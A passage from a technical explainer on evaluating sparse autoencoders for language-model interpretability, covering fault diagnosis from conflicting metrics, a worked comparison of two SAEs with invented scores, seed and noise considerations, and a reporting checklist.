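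Evidence from 2026 is modest. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studies how SAEs handle concepts missing from their training data. It suggests that if an SAE represents one concept unusually badly while the others are unaffected, that concept may be new. Latents could exclude most unfamiliar inputs, but in a test on photographs, giving unfamiliar images more weight raised the error on familiar ones from 0.041 to 0.066 for a ReLU SAE and from 0.019 to 0.049 for a TopK SAE. These results concern noticing unfamiliar data, so they are only indirect evidence about discovering what a language model represents.

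A stronger test would hide a concept from the evaluators and compare how often they find it with an SAE and with simpler tools in the same amount of time. No large test of this kind appears to exist as of early December 2026. Until then, an auditor can treat an SAE's latents as leads and check each one by other means. Finding no relevant latent is weaker evidence than finding one, because SAEs can miss most rare features, as they did in the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

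### From a conflict to a likely fault

The pattern of conflicting scores often suggests what to check next, but the evaluator should first confirm that both SAEs have the same width and L0.

| Conflict | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good reconstruction at low L0, but weak probing and overlapping decoder directions | Feature mixing | Retrain at a higher L0. If the overlap remains, try a wider dictionary |
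| Good sparsity and reconstruction, but a general latent misses some clear cases | Absorption | Collect the missed cases and see whether a more specific latent fires on them |
| Interpretability rises with width, but the best single latent detects less of a concept | Splitting | Probe with five latents and see whether they cover the concept together |
| Explained variance rises, but latents fire on the wrong inputs | An encoder that overfits, choosing latents that happen to fit the activation | Use a simpler encoder or fewer encoding steps and repeat the probing |
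| Latents are easy to describe but hardly change the output | Readable latents with weak effects | Amplify them, measure the change in the next token, and describe that effect |
| Detection is excellent on the original texts and poor on new ones | A latent narrower than its description | Test translations, paraphrases and other sources of text |

These diagnoses are provisional, and some faults look alike at first. For example, under both splitting and absorption, a single latent can detect a concept poorly while five together detect it well. Examining the cases the single latent misses is usually enough to distinguish the two, because absorption leaves a broad latent with narrow gaps, while splitting leaves only narrow latents.

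A latent can have a weak effect even when the SAE is sound, because the model may represent a concept without using it for the text in question. Before rejecting the latent, the evaluator should amplify it in contexts where the concept ought to matter.

### A worked decision

Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two SAEs, A and B, with the same width and L0, trained on the same layer of the same model. The scores below are invented. The last column gives the smallest reliable differences that Chanin measured on a public SAE, with one evaluation run per score.

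| Metric | A | B | Gap | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 | |
| Automated interpretability | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.775 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | |

The interpretability gap is within the noise, so the SAEs are tied on that metric, but the sae-probes gap is three times the threshold. Rerunning both metrics on A and B would confirm this.

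Chanin's table gives no threshold for explained variance, but the evaluator can recompute explained variance on several fresh samples of text. If A leads by about 0.03 every time, evaluation noise does not explain the gap. For absorption, which the audit leaves out, the evaluator can compare the two SAEs' scores letter by letter. If the SAEs were equally prone to absorption and the letters were independent, B would score lower on at least 20 of the 26 letters only about 0.5% of the time.

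A reliable difference can still be too small to matter. On 1,000 texts, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.763 makes 237 mistakes, and one with an accuracy of 0.775 makes 225. The difference in absorption could matter more, because absorption causes systematic mistakes.

On these scores, A is the better choice for replacing activations, because it leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, compared with 23% for B. But if B raises the language model's loss less, B is the better replacement for anyone who cares about the model's output.

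B is better for concept detection because its single latents are more accurate and less prone to absorption. Someone with labelled examples should compare it with logistic regression on the original activations before using either SAE. B is also better for reading latents by hand, because the two SAEs tie on interpretability and B has less absorption. None of the four scores shows which SAE is better for steering, so anyone choosing one for that purpose has to test steering directly.

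An evaluator who only needs to choose between these two trained SAEs doesn't need to retrain them. Claiming that B's design is better requires training with several seeds, because B may have had a lucky seed. In Chanin's audit, several metrics gave a different winner among similar SAEs for each of three seeds. These metrics included sae-probes with 16 latents, although the one-latent version was more consistent.

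The number of seeds needed depends on how much the scores vary between them. With three seeds per design, an average gap of 0.012 is reliable only if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 0.005. With five seeds, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.008. Gaps in explained variance and absorption need the same check before the evaluator attributes them to the design.

Minimum requirements can change the decision. If an application needs an explained variance of at least 0.79, B is unsuitable no matter how well it detects concepts. Setting such limits before looking at the scores prevents the evaluator from choosing limits that favour a preferred SAE.

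### Reporting checklist

- State the intended use, the main metric for it and any minimum requirements, all chosen before the comparison.
- Give the model, layer, training data, dictionary width, measured L0 and share of latents that never fire.
- Report explained variance together with the increase in the model's loss, and say what the loss calculation uses as its baseline.
- Describe the texts in the interpretability test and give the score for always answering "inactive". Smith and colleagues also recommend an average weighted by how often each latent fires.
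- For concept detection, report accuracy with one latent and with several, plus absorption and the number of main latents per concept.
- For steering, report the measured effect on the output, how the latents were chosen, and results on examples that played no part in choosing them.
- Give the number of evaluation runs and training seeds, with the spread across each.
- Include a partly random SAE and the strongest simple method for the task, tuned with as much care as the SAE.
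- Publish every metric computed, including those on which the preferred SAE lost.
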